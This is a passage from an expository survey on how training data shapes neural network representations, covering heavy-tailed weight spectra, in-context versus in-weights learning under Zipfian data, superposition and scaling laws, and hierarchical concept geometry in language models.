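The shape of a heavy-tailed weight spectrum can also come from the task. In Nakamuta and Teramae's model, the exponent learned for activations depends on how the target's strength falls from one direction to the next. The preprint *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a related effect in the weights of a simplified attention layer.

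The layer scores each pair of tokens by the inner product of Wᵀx and Wᵀx′, where x and x′ are the tokens' vectors. The tokens are isotropic, so any structure must come from the target, which uses a fixed matrix S₀ in place of WWᵀ. The researchers add weight decay and work out the solution that minimizes the loss. Up to scale, the nonzero eigenvalues of the trained WWᵀ are the positive eigenvalues of

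S₀ + δZ − εI,

where Z is a random symmetric matrix and I is the identity. The noise level δ comes from having a limited number of examples, and the threshold ε comes from weight decay. With more examples, both become less important, and the network recovers weaker parts of the target.

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue of S₀ is proportional to i^(−0.75). A target eigenvalue stands out from the noise once it exceeds δ, by a standard result about random matrices. If δ is a tenth of the largest eigenvalue and ε is negligible, 21 eigenvalues stand out. If δ falls to a hundredth, 464 do. Each recovered direction first appears as an outlier, and together the outliers form a tail. Eigenvalues far above δ and ε are nearly proportional to those of the target, so this part of the tail has the target's rank exponent of 0.75, which corresponds to a density exponent of about 2.33.

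In simulations with 400-dimensional tokens, the heavy tail appeared when the number of training examples rose from 4,000 to 400,000. When the target had a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, the learned eigenvalues separated into a second bulk instead. Because both cases used the same kind of layer and isotropic inputs, the comparison supports the view that the learned weights inherit the heavy tail from the target.

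The mechanism may not be specific to attention. Boncoraglio and colleagues build on analyses of shallow networks whose neurons square their inputs, which also learn a matrix from indirect measurements. Their formulas for how test error falls with the number of examples match those from one of these analyses. Because the match is in test error, it only indirectly supports a shared explanation of the spectra.

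Boncoraglio and colleagues suggest that spectra in attention layers vary because of differences in the task, not in optimization or architecture. Their theory cannot establish this for real transformers, because it describes only the minimum of the loss. Adam reached the predicted minimum in their simulations, but the theory does not cover how training gets there or networks that stop elsewhere. The learner also affects the spectrum through weight decay, which removes weak eigenvalues. For power-law targets, the analysis also relies on a conjecture, supported by their simulations, that the formulas hold beyond the range for which they were derived.

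### Structure and repulsion between eigenvalues

Hodgkinson and colleagues propose that heavy tails can also arise when a network restricts the eigenvectors of its feature matrices. Their high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur model makes the probability density of N eigenvalues proportional to

Π_i e^(−V(λ_i)) · Π_{i<j} |λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/N).

The first product gives each eigenvalue its own distribution, set by the function V. The second makes two eigenvalues unlikely to be close together, which is another form of repulsion. When κ = N, the repulsion is as strong as in an unrestricted random symmetric matrix, and when κ = 0, the eigenvalues are independent.

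A two-by-two matrix shows why restricting the eigenvectors weakens repulsion. If the diagonal entries are a and c and both off-diagonal entries are b, the gap between the eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²). The gap is nearly zero only if a is close to c and b is close to zero, which rarely happen together. If the eigenvectors have to point along the coordinate axes, the matrix is diagonal and b is always zero. The gap is then small whenever a is close to c, so close eigenvalues are much more common.

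For larger matrices, κ depends on the type of restriction. For a feature matrix with a row for each of 10 outputs on each of 1,000 examples, κ is 10,000 with no restriction. It is about 100 if every eigenvector is a product of a pattern over outputs and a pattern over examples, which some researchers have suggested is roughly true of neural networks. It is about 9 if the examples do not interact at all.

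Strong repulsion keeps the eigenvalues in a nearly rigid arrangement, which in a large matrix gives the sharp edges of the Marchenko-Pastur law. If κ stays finite as the matrix grows, single eigenvalues can stray much further from the rest. For features without a power law in Σ, the model gives a tail with density exponent

1 + (κ/2)(1/γ − 1),

where γ is a parameter between 0 and 1 that reflects the matrix's proportions. With γ = ½, lowering κ from 4 to 2 lowers the exponent from 3 to 2, which is a heavier tail. For weights, the model gives a tail with an exponential cutoff instead of a pure power law. In neither case do the entries need to have heavy tails, so the model avoids the main problem with Kesten's mechanism.

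Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to their small image networks. Infinite κ, with a covariance that accounts for spikes, matched the random-like spectra, while the heavier-tailed spectra required κ values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. All these networks had the same architecture and images but different batch sizes, so κ cannot be a fixed property of the architecture. The fits also do not show that restricted eigenvectors caused the tails, because the researchers chose κ to match each spectrum.

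The spacing of singular values is a reason to doubt the model. In the model, when κ is fixed and N is large, neighboring eigenvalues behave almost like independent points, so small gaps between them are common. But Thamm and colleagues found that small gaps were as rare in trained layers as in unrestricted random matrices. The model may therefore describe the overall shape of weight spectra correctly without identifying the mechanism behind it.

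Later results also complicate the link between structure and good performance. Hodgkinson and colleagues interpret a smaller κ as a stronger bias in the model and associate it with better generalization. But Wilson and colleagues found that language models reached the best ratio of κ to the scale parameter early in training, and κ then increased as the models improved.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

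| Explanation | Role of the data | Role of the optimizer | Role of the architecture | Distinguishing experiment | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data covariance | Sets the exponent | None in the strict version | Changes only the constant | Train different architectures on the same data | Fitted weight exponents differ, but the theorem concerns features |
| Gradient noise | Makes gradients vary between batches | Learning rate and batch size set the strength of the noise | Affects how noise changes the weights | Train on the full batch | Heavy tails still appear |
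| Large steps | Supply a direction to learn | Determines whether and when a spike spreads | Width affects the necessary step size | Use isotropic inputs, full batches and several step sizes | Larger steps produce tails sooner |
| Power-law target | Sets the exponent through the target | Has to reach the minimum; weight decay sets a cutoff | Must be able to represent the target | Change the target's spectrum and keep the learner | Done for simplified attention; the tail depends on the target |
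| Structured features | Can add spikes or a power law of its own | Can change κ | Restricts the eigenvectors | Predict κ from the architecture before measuring the tail | κ fitted afterward, not predicted |

Several of these causes could operate in the same network. Heavy tails can appear in full-batch training, so they don't require gradient noise. The attention model shows that a power law in the target can be enough to produce them. It is harder to tell whether large steps can create a heavy tail when the data have no preferred direction.

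The experiments of Kothapalli and colleagues come close to answering this question, but their target is extremely uneven, with all the signal in one of 1,000 directions. A cleaner experiment would use isotropic inputs and a flat target, in which every direction matters equally, and compare small with large full-batch steps. None of the studies described here made that comparison. A heavy tail that appeared only with large steps would be strong evidence that the optimizer creates it. If no tail appeared, large steps would seem to produce one only by reshaping unevenness already in the target. There is some reason to expect no tail, because a flat target gives the first gradient no dominant direction from which a spike could grow.

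## Experiments that change how often things occur in the data

Merullo and colleagues linked linear representations of factual relations to how often facts appear in the training text, but they did not change any frequencies. With artificial data, researchers can vary the frequencies while keeping the network and its training the same.

### Learning from the context or in the weights

In an early experiment of this kind, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which properties of the training data favor in-context learning and which favor in-weights learning. In-context learning is the ability of a trained network to learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights. For example, a language model that reads several sentences with made-up labels can often label the next one correctly.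 In-weights learning uses gradient descent to store the answers in the weights over many training steps.

The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label a transformer had to predict. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could memorize the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the first eight images included three examples of the ninth image's character, so the transformer could also copy the label from the context. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most common label was not enough.

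Both strategies give the right answer on a bursty sequence. To find out which one the trained network had adopted, Chan and colleagues tested it on sequences that only one strategy can solve. The in-context test used two characters that the network had never seen, with randomly assigned labels and four examples of each, so guessing would succeed half the time. The in-weights test used familiar characters but included no example of the one the network had to label.

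A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Using more characters had the same effect. Chan and colleagues kept 90% of the sequences bursty and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, then to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored copies. Each character became rarer, so the network had fewer chances to memorize it. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the network with 1,600 characters memorized them more slowly even when the number of exposures to each character was the same.

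### A compromise at a Zipf exponent of 1

In these experiments, all characters were equally common overall, and no network kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then made the frequency of the k-th most common of the 12,800 characters proportional to k^(−a) and varied *a* from 0 to 3. With *a* = 0, the network learned only from context. As *a* increased, in-context learning declined and the network began to memorize the ten most common characters. It performed well above chance on both tests only at *a* = 1. It did not memorize the rare characters at any exponent.

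An exponent of 1 may allow both because a few characters then occur often enough for the network to memorize them, while most of the data still consists of characters too rare to memorize. The ten most common characters account for 0.08% of all occurrences when *a* = 0, 29% when *a* = 1 and 94% when *a* = 2. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent near 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and note that the best exponent may differ under other training conditions.

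In-context learning thus depends on the frequency distribution but does not resemble it. The Zipf exponent affects which strategy the network adopts, but neither strategy has an exponent that could match it. The tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show what changed inside the network. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) connects burstiness with internal circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation together. When examples of the relevant class appeared more often within a sequence, training tended to skip an early phase in which a circuit memorizes pairs in the weights. The evidence for this effect is a set of accuracy curves recorded during training.

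The architecture matters too. Chan and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network, a simple one and an LSTM, which has a more elaborate internal memory. The data contained 1,600 equally common characters, and 90% of the sequences were bursty. A transformer trained on the same data learned in context. The researchers matched the recurrent networks to the transformer in size and tried many learning rates, but no recurrent network ever exceeded chance on the in-context test.

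### How later work changed the picture

Recurrent networks can learn in context when the task requires it. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained 13 architectures, including LSTMs, on tasks such as recalling which symbol had followed another earlier in the sequence. The pairings changed with every sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. All 13 architectures learned from context, although the recurrent networks did well only with a few settings. Their failure on the Omniglot data may therefore have occurred because memorization was also possible there, or because the images made the task harder.

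The length of training also matters. Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) found that with much longer training in the same setting, in-context learning disappeared while the training loss continued to fall, even when the network could have solved every training sequence from context alone. Burstier data made in-context learning peak higher and decline more slowly. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduced the decline in a simpler setting and found that the network ended with a hybrid strategy that combined the labels in the context with what it had stored in its weights.

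Class frequencies could explain both the rise and the fall of in-context learning. In the theoretical model of *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), rare classes favor in-context learning because the network has seen too few examples to memorize them. With enough training, it sees many examples of even these classes, and in-weights learning takes over. The same Zipfian data can therefore favor different strategies at different times. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) adds that a more uneven distribution pushes the network toward in-weights learning for common items and in-context learning for rare ones.

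Some evidence suggests that burstiness matters in ordinary text too. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) compared several ways of assembling text into training sequences and measured burstiness by the Zipf exponent within each sequence, which is lower when the sequence is burstier. (Chan and colleagues instead varied the exponent of the whole dataset.) Burstier sequences often led to better in-context learning. But one method did significantly better than another with the same exponent, so burstiness cannot be the only relevant property.

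### When features outnumber dimensions

Frequencies in the data may also determine how much a network gains from being larger. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size and of the amount of training data, relations called neural scaling laws. Many theories attribute these laws to a power law in the data. Two recent studies test this idea by changing the data, but they mainly measure loss, which describes how well a network predicts and not how it arranges its representations.

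Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small model, adapted from one by the AI company Anthropic, that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input x has n features, most of which are zero at any time. Feature i is active with probability p_i, and its value is then a random number between 0 and 2. The network computes

h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b),

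where h has only m dimensions, far fewer than n. Training adjusts W and b to make y as close as possible to x. Row i of W, written W_i, is the vector that represents feature i. If more than m features have vectors of substantial length, the vectors must overlap. This is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

Liu and colleagues controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay. With ordinary weight decay, only vectors that reduce the error enough remain long, and the vectors of rare features shrink to almost zero. They also used negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every vector toward 1 and so keeps all the features represented. They could therefore vary the degree of superposition and the frequencies of features in the data independently.

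With weak superposition, the network ideally represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the others. The average square of an active value is 4/3, so the loss is

L = (4/3)·(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_n).

If p_i falls as i^(−α) with α above 1, and n is much larger than m, this sum falls as m^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.5, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 29%. If the frequencies fall exponentially instead, so does the loss. The loss therefore follows a power law only if the frequencies do, and its exponent depends on α.

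### Why overlaps shrink as one over the width

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and most of the error comes from overlaps. If only feature j is active, with value v, the output for another feature i should be zero. Before the bias and the ReLU are applied, that output is v·(W_i·W_j), so the squared error is proportional to the squared overlap (W_i·W_j)². Liu and colleagues argue that the bias and the ReLU do not change how this error depends on width.

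For two random vectors W_i and W_j of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is exactly 1/m. If we rotate the space so that W_j points along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of W_i. The squares of W_i's m coordinates add up to 1, and they all have the same average because its direction is random, so each averages 1/m.

Training can arrange the vectors better than chance, but not by much. Put the inner products of all n vectors into an n-by-n matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal and is then n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others gives the lowest possible average squared overlap:

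(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.0090, compared with 0.0100 for random vectors. When the number of features is much larger than the number of dimensions, m, both values are close to 1/m, so doubling m roughly halves the interference, regardless of how often each feature occurs.

Liu and colleagues varied how often features occur, using 10,240 features, model widths from 8 to 1,024, and three frequency distributions. With strong superposition, the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 1.01 when the frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly. With weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. The exponent therefore comes from the frequencies under weak superposition, while under strong superposition it comes from learning, since it changes with weight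 decay but only a little with the frequencies.

This independence from the data ends when the frequencies are very uneven. In the trained models, roughly the m²/2 most frequent features had nearly orthogonal vectors, while rarer features overlapped more. If the rarer features account for most of the loss, the loss falls at about the same rate as their total frequency. Summing the frequencies i^(−α) from about m²/2 onward gives a loss proportional to m^(−2(α−1)). The measured exponent was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the data affect the exponent once α exceeds about 1.5. Liu and colleagues present this rule as an observation because they did not solve the model exactly.

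They also used the modified optimizer to impose strong superposition. In a later preprint, *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) changed the width instead. Their data had 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks still gave some features substantial vectors and the rest vectors close to zero. Above a critical width, the networks represented all the features, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m only above that width.

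If E features are active on average, the critical width grows roughly in proportion to E·ln(n/E), so doubling E from 50 to 100 raises it by about 74%. Uneven frequencies raise the critical width further, though they lower the loss. The data help determine when the 1/m law applies, even where they do not set its exponent.

Superposition may also weaken the influence of data on the speed of learning. The preprint *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) presents a model in which, without superposition, statistics of the data partly determine the exponent with which loss falls over training time. Superposition mixes the features, so the network no longer learns each one at its own rate.

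### The check on language models

To compare the theory with real language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. A language model's final matrix, or head, has one row per token, and these rows correspond to the vectors W_i. They examined four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The vocabularies are many times larger than the widths, yet every token had a row of substantial length, so the heads are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy to fit an exponent.

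Token frequencies had an exponent close to 1, for which the small model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. Language models cannot reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable, so Liu and colleagues fitted

L = C/m^a + a constant,

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and test text. The fitted exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, another family of language models, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

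The overlaps are direct evidence about representations, but the observed trend does not show that training arranged the rows, because random rows would also have average squared overlaps of 1/m. The losses are even harder to interpret because the wider models were generally deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss and suggest that its contribution may decline at a similar rate. They also did not retrain any language model with different token frequencies, which would be the closest equivalent of their experiment on the small model.

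Two 2026 preprints by other researchers differ on how far the result extends. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review, concludes that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but do not show why loss falls with size in the network as a whole. *Neural Scaling Universality* argues that the 1/m law holds across many kinds of data, but calls the evidence on width from the Pythia models less conclusive than the evidence on training time, because these models cover a limited range of sizes.

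### Scaling laws without power-law data

A power law in the loss can also appear when the data contain none. In the preprint *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges. Each pair of nodes had the same chance of being joined, so most nodes had close to the average of 13 neighbors. The nodes served as tokens. At each step, the walk moved to a neighbor chosen uniformly at random, and the transformer had to predict the next node. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the transitions between them followed a power law.

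The researchers varied the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to N^(−α) when D was fixed, or to D^(−β) when N was fixed. On average, α was 1.03 and β was 0.75. To check the curve's shape, they also fitted a constant plus an exponential, which has the same number of free parameters. Its mean squared error was about 7 times that of the power law for the parameter curves and about 24 times for the token curves. This is good evidence against an exponential, though other curves might fit as well as a power law.

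They also trained two-layer transformers on other graphs and on simplified versions of language.

| Training sequences | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Scale-free graph, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Word-pair model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
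| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In a scale-free graph, the number of neighbors per node follows a power law. Introducing this power law hardly changed the exponent for tokens, whereas changing the size of an ordinary random graph greatly changed both exponents. The data therefore affect the exponents even when they contain no power law. The exact values are uncertain because the results on random graphs required careful searches for good training settings and the fits were sensitive to the range of sizes included.

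### What counting alone can explain

Some of these power laws need no special explanation, because even a simple table of counts would produce one. Suppose the table estimates each transition probability by the share of visits to a node after which the walk made that transition. With D tokens, a node v of frequency p(v) occurs about D·p(v) times. If it has d(v) neighbors, the errors in its estimated probabilities add about

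(d(v) − 1) / (2D·p(v))

to the cross-entropy at that node. To get the average over the whole walk, multiply by p(v) and add up the nodes. The frequencies cancel, which leaves (2E − n)/(2D) for a graph with E edges and n nodes. For the graph with 8,192 nodes, this is about 49,200/D, or 0.0049 after ten million tokens and 0.00049 after a hundred million.

The excess loss therefore falls with an exponent of 1. Common nodes contribute more to the loss, but the table estimates their transitions more accurately. These two effects cancel, so uneven frequencies do not change the exponent once every node has occurred many times.

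Barkeshli and colleagues derive this baseline themselves. It explains why loss falls as a power of sample size without assuming a power law in the data. It does not explain why the transformer's loss fell more slowly than the table's, with an exponent of 0.75. It also does not explain the exponent for parameters, because the table's size is fixed.

The parameter exponent may come partly from the learning process. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that small models often have the capacity for a better solution but fail to learn it. They suggest that larger models might make good solutions easier for gradient descent to reach. If models of every size were trained as well as possible, the power law in the number of parameters might even disappear.

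### From pairs of words to real text

The simplified languages separate word frequencies from the other structure of text. The bigram model chooses each token using only the one before it, with probabilities taken from web text. The texts generated by small transformers also contain longer-range structure, and real text contains even more. The exponent for parameters fell from 0.98 for bigram text to 0.50 for real text.

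Most of the decrease in the exponent, which Barkeshli and colleagues describe as steady, occurred between the word-pair model and the text from a one-layer transformer. The last three exponents are too close to rank reliably, since each varied by about 0.06 to 0.13 between dataset sizes. The word-pair model still has a Zipf-like distribution of token frequencies, although the researchers removed pairs that occurred five times or fewer. Token frequencies alone are therefore unlikely to explain why the parameter exponent for real text is only half that of the word-pair model.

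None of these experiments shows whether the networks' representations follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in the activations even when the data have none, and that these might then produce the power law in the loss, but they did not measure the activations. The loss curves cannot show whether the activations follow a power law, because two exponentials can also combine to produce a power law in the loss, as *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* shows with an example.

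The transformers trained on random graphs would be good subjects for a direct test, because the nodes are almost equally frequent and the eigenvalues of the graph's adjacency matrix follow a semicircle rather than a power law. If training nevertheless produced a power-law eigenspectrum in the activations, that spectrum would be difficult to explain as a copy of the data.

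## Hierarchical data and hierarchical geometry

Everyday categories form a tree. A canary is a bird, a bird is an animal, and an animal is an organism. If a network's representations also form groups within groups, the grouping may come from the data, since birds share more properties with each other than with plants. Or training might produce such groups whatever the data contain. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by using artificial data with a known tree.

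### Four items and their properties

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) applied their earlier exact solutions to a two-layer linear network that learns which properties belong to which items. They wanted to explain why children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones.

Their small example has a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The animals can move, the plants have roots, and each item has its own property: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Adding a property that all four share, such as growing, makes the arithmetic clearer. The canary then shares two properties with the salmon (growing and moving) and only one with each plant.

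The singular value decomposition splits the matrix of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two go together. In the two-layer network, the strength of a mode at time t is

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is its strength at the start. A network with a single layer can compute the same functions, but the strength of each mode is s(1 − e^(−t)) if it starts from zero. The table compares the two when a₀ is 0.001.

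| Mode | Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | Singular value | Half learned with two layers | Half learned with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | +, +, +, + | 2.65 | t = 1.5 | t = 0.7 |
| Animals against plants | +, +, −, − | 1.73 | t = 2.2 | t = 0.7 |
| Canary against salmon | +, −, 0, 0 | 1 | t = 3.5 | t = 0.7 |
| Oak against rose | 0, 0, +, − | 1 | t = 3.5 | t = 0.7 |

The modes and their strengths come from the data, but when each mode is learned depends on the learner. A two-layer network learns broad distinctions first, and it learns each distinction fairly suddenly after a long delay, whereas a one-layer network learns them all together.

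The hidden layer goes through the same stages. At t = 2.6, the squared distance is 0.31 between canary and salmon but already 1.58 between canary and oak. By the end of training, the two squared distances are 2 and 2.73. The division between animals and plants is therefore much sharper in the middle of training than in the final network.

The stages also cause temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned that the salmon is an animal, but not yet how it differs from the canary, it gives "the salmon can fly" a positive score. In this example, the score rises to about 0.38 before returning to 0. The one-layer network never makes this mistake, although it trains on the same data.

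### Larger trees and other structures

To go beyond four items, Saxe and colleagues generated data by a process like evolution. Each property passes down a tree from the root and has a small chance of changing on every branch, so items that separated recently have more in common. They calculated the modes and found that they follow the branches, and that broader distinctions have larger singular values.

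The network has no built-in bias toward broad categories. When the researchers made categories in the middle of the tree, such as birds and fish, unusually different from each other, those distinctions had larger singular values and gained an advantage in learning. Karkada and colleagues point out that the same kind of network learns a circular representation of items from a repeating lattice, so it does not impose a tree on other data. The geometry therefore changes with the data even when the learner stays the same, as it must if the geometry is inherited from the data.

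However, a network doesn't learn to represent every category in the data. Suppose 40 items out of 1,000 form a category with 40 characteristic properties out of 1,600. If these properties occur in 60% of the category's items and 20% of other cases, the network can learn the category. If they occur in only 50% of its items, the formula of Saxe and colleagues puts the category below the threshold for learning, and the network doesn't learn it at all.

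### A grammar with synonyms

In these examples, the number of properties two items share reveals the tree. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data in which the tree is harder to find, generated by a grammar called the random hierarchy model.

Each example starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, further rules replace each of those with s symbols from a lower-level vocabulary, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and must predict the class. In an image, the corresponding levels might be a person, a face, an eye and an edge.

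Besides s and L, the model has three parameters: the number of classes n_c, the number of symbols v in each vocabulary, and the number of alternative rules m for each symbol. The m strings that can replace the same symbol are synonyms. The researchers draw the rules at random once for each task, but never let one string stand for two symbols.

Suppose n_c, v and m are all 8, s is 2 and L is 3. Each input then has eight symbols, and generating it takes seven choices, each among eight rules, so each class has 8⁷ strings, or about 2.1 million. The eight classes together contain every possible string exactly once. The inputs alone therefore have no structure, and the tree exists only in the relation between strings and classes.

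Deep networks learn this task from about

n_c·m^L

examples, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or 0.02% of all the strings. By "learn", Cagnetta and colleagues mean that the error on new strings falls below a tenth of the error from guessing.

### How synonyms become interchangeable

The formula comes from counting how often pairs of symbols occur in each class. There are mv = 64 possible pairs at the start of the string. Each class can reach this position by m^L = 512 routes, so each pair gets 8 on average. Because the rules are random, the number per pair varies by about √8, or 35% of the average. These differences are the signal that links a pair to a class.

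In a training set of P examples, a given pair appears in a given class about P/512 times. Random sampling makes this count vary by roughly √(P/512), which is 35% of the count when P is 4,096. With fewer examples, this noise is a larger share of the count and hides the signal.

Synonyms have the same true frequencies in every class, so a learner can identify them by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues show how gradient descent does this in a simplified network. The first gradient step changes a hidden neuron's response to a pair by an amount that depends only on how often the pair occurs in each class. With enough data, all synonyms therefore produce the same response.

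To test for this in deep networks, the researchers replaced strings with their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to the difference between its activations for two random inputs. A value near 1 means the layer's activations differ about as much for synonyms as for random inputs, and 0 means the exchange doesn't change them. The value dropped at about the same number of training examples as the error did. Exchanges at the lowest level of the grammar no longer affected activations from the second layer on, and exchanges at each higher level stopped affecting them one layer later.

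The layers thus reproduce the levels of the tree, but as the training set grows, the network becomes insensitive to synonyms at all levels together, whereas the linear network learns the broadest level first. The two studies also measure different things, since Saxe and colleagues follow one network through time and Cagnetta and colleagues compare training sets of different sizes.

A tree in the data does not guarantee that a network will learn a hierarchical representation. Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the grammar in which every low-level string is equally common in all classes. The hierarchy remained, but deep networks performed close to chance, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. With the original grammar, two-layer networks and deep networks in the lazy regime, where features barely change during training, also failed to learn efficiently.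 The representation's hierarchy therefore depends both on correlations between strings and classes in the data and on a learner that is deep enough and changes its features.

In this model, all the alternative rules for a symbol are equally likely, whereas words in a language vary in frequency. Cagnetta and colleagues proposed making some rules more common than others, which might replace the single threshold with several, one for each range of frequencies. They also suggested looking for insensitivity to synonyms in language models. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) later extended the theory toward language. Karkada and colleagues cite that work as evidence that simple correlations are learned first.

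### Parent and child concepts in language models

A language model receives no labels from a tree of categories, but its representations may still reflect one. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) began with the idea that adding a vector for "animal" to the context vector should make animal words more likely without making "dog" more likely relative to "eagle".

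If a is the vector for "animal" and g(y) is the token vector of word y, adding a changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by

a·(g(dog) − g(eagle)).

This has to be zero, so every animal word must have the same inner product with a. Park and colleagues prove that, if exact vectors of this kind exist, the vector for a parent concept like "animal" is at right angles both to the differences between its children ("bird" minus "mammal") and to the difference between a child and the parent ("bird" minus "animal").

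"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" represents a category as a polytope, a solid with flat sides, whose corners are the vectors of the category's members. For example, the vectors for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish are the corners of a tetrahedron.

Right angles depend on the choice of coordinates, so Park and colleagues first whiten the token vectors, giving them equal variance in every direction.

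They tested the theory on Gemma 2B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. For each of 593 noun concepts, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and checked it on the rest. The remaining words had values near 1 and random words had values near 0, on a scale where 1 means a word belongs to the concept and 0 means it does not. The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's was also nearly at right angles to the parent's vector.

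The vectors worked as intended on average. Adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" changed the log-odds between animal and plant words by 5.13, but changed the log-odds between reptile and mammal words by only −0.06. The change varied across individual pairs of reptile and mammal words, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

The theorem describes what such vectors must look like. Park and colleagues do not try to explain why training would produce them, and they doubt that gradient descent finds exact ones.

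### Right angles between meaningless concepts

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears without a hierarchy to explain it. They applied the original code to five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". These also produced right angles and polytopes, and so did animal categories in a random, untrained matrix of token vectors. Words for joy were centered near zero on the axis for sadness, although the researchers expected opposites to have negative values.

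They attribute this to whitening, which makes token vectors as close to orthogonal as possible. Suppose all word vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, and the vector for a category is the average of its word vectors. If the parent category has n words, its vector's squared length is 1/n. Its inner product with any subcategory's vector is also 1/n, whichever words the subcategory contains. The difference between the child and parent vectors is therefore exactly orthogonal to the parent vector, even if the categories are meaningless.

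Gemma has 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. But the cosine similarity of two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02, so the argument still holds approximately. The polytopes are even less informative, because in this many dimensions four random points almost always form a tetrahedron, and another random point almost never lies inside it.

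Park and colleagues had included controls for some of these effects. In one, they replaced the true parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors would also produce a cosine far from 0. If two unrelated vectors have equal length and are at right angles, subtracting one from the other gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is −0.71.

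Another control is more convincing. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the right angles remained, as Golechha and colleagues' argument predicts. The researchers then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all the words in the child's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine moved to about −0.2. In the idealized example with averages, it would be −0.24 for a parent with twice as many words as its child. With Gemma's real vectors, the cosine stayed near 0.

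Real animal words therefore have something in common that a random set of words lacks. The test on unused words supports this, because their values fell from near 1 to near 0 after shuffling. The objection succeeds against the polytopes and against right angles as evidence on their own, but it does not explain these two results.

### A tree in word co-occurrences

The shared component might come from the statistics of text. When Karkada and colleagues explained the circle of months, they said the geometry of hierarchies was still unexplained. Two of them, Nava and Wyart, have since proposed an explanation. Their preprint, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), replaces distance in time with distance in WordNet.

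They find that words closer together in the hierarchy co-occur more often, relative to chance. On average, the entries of the co-occurrence matrix M* fall roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words. For a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, they use the function

1.967·exp(−1.235·distance).

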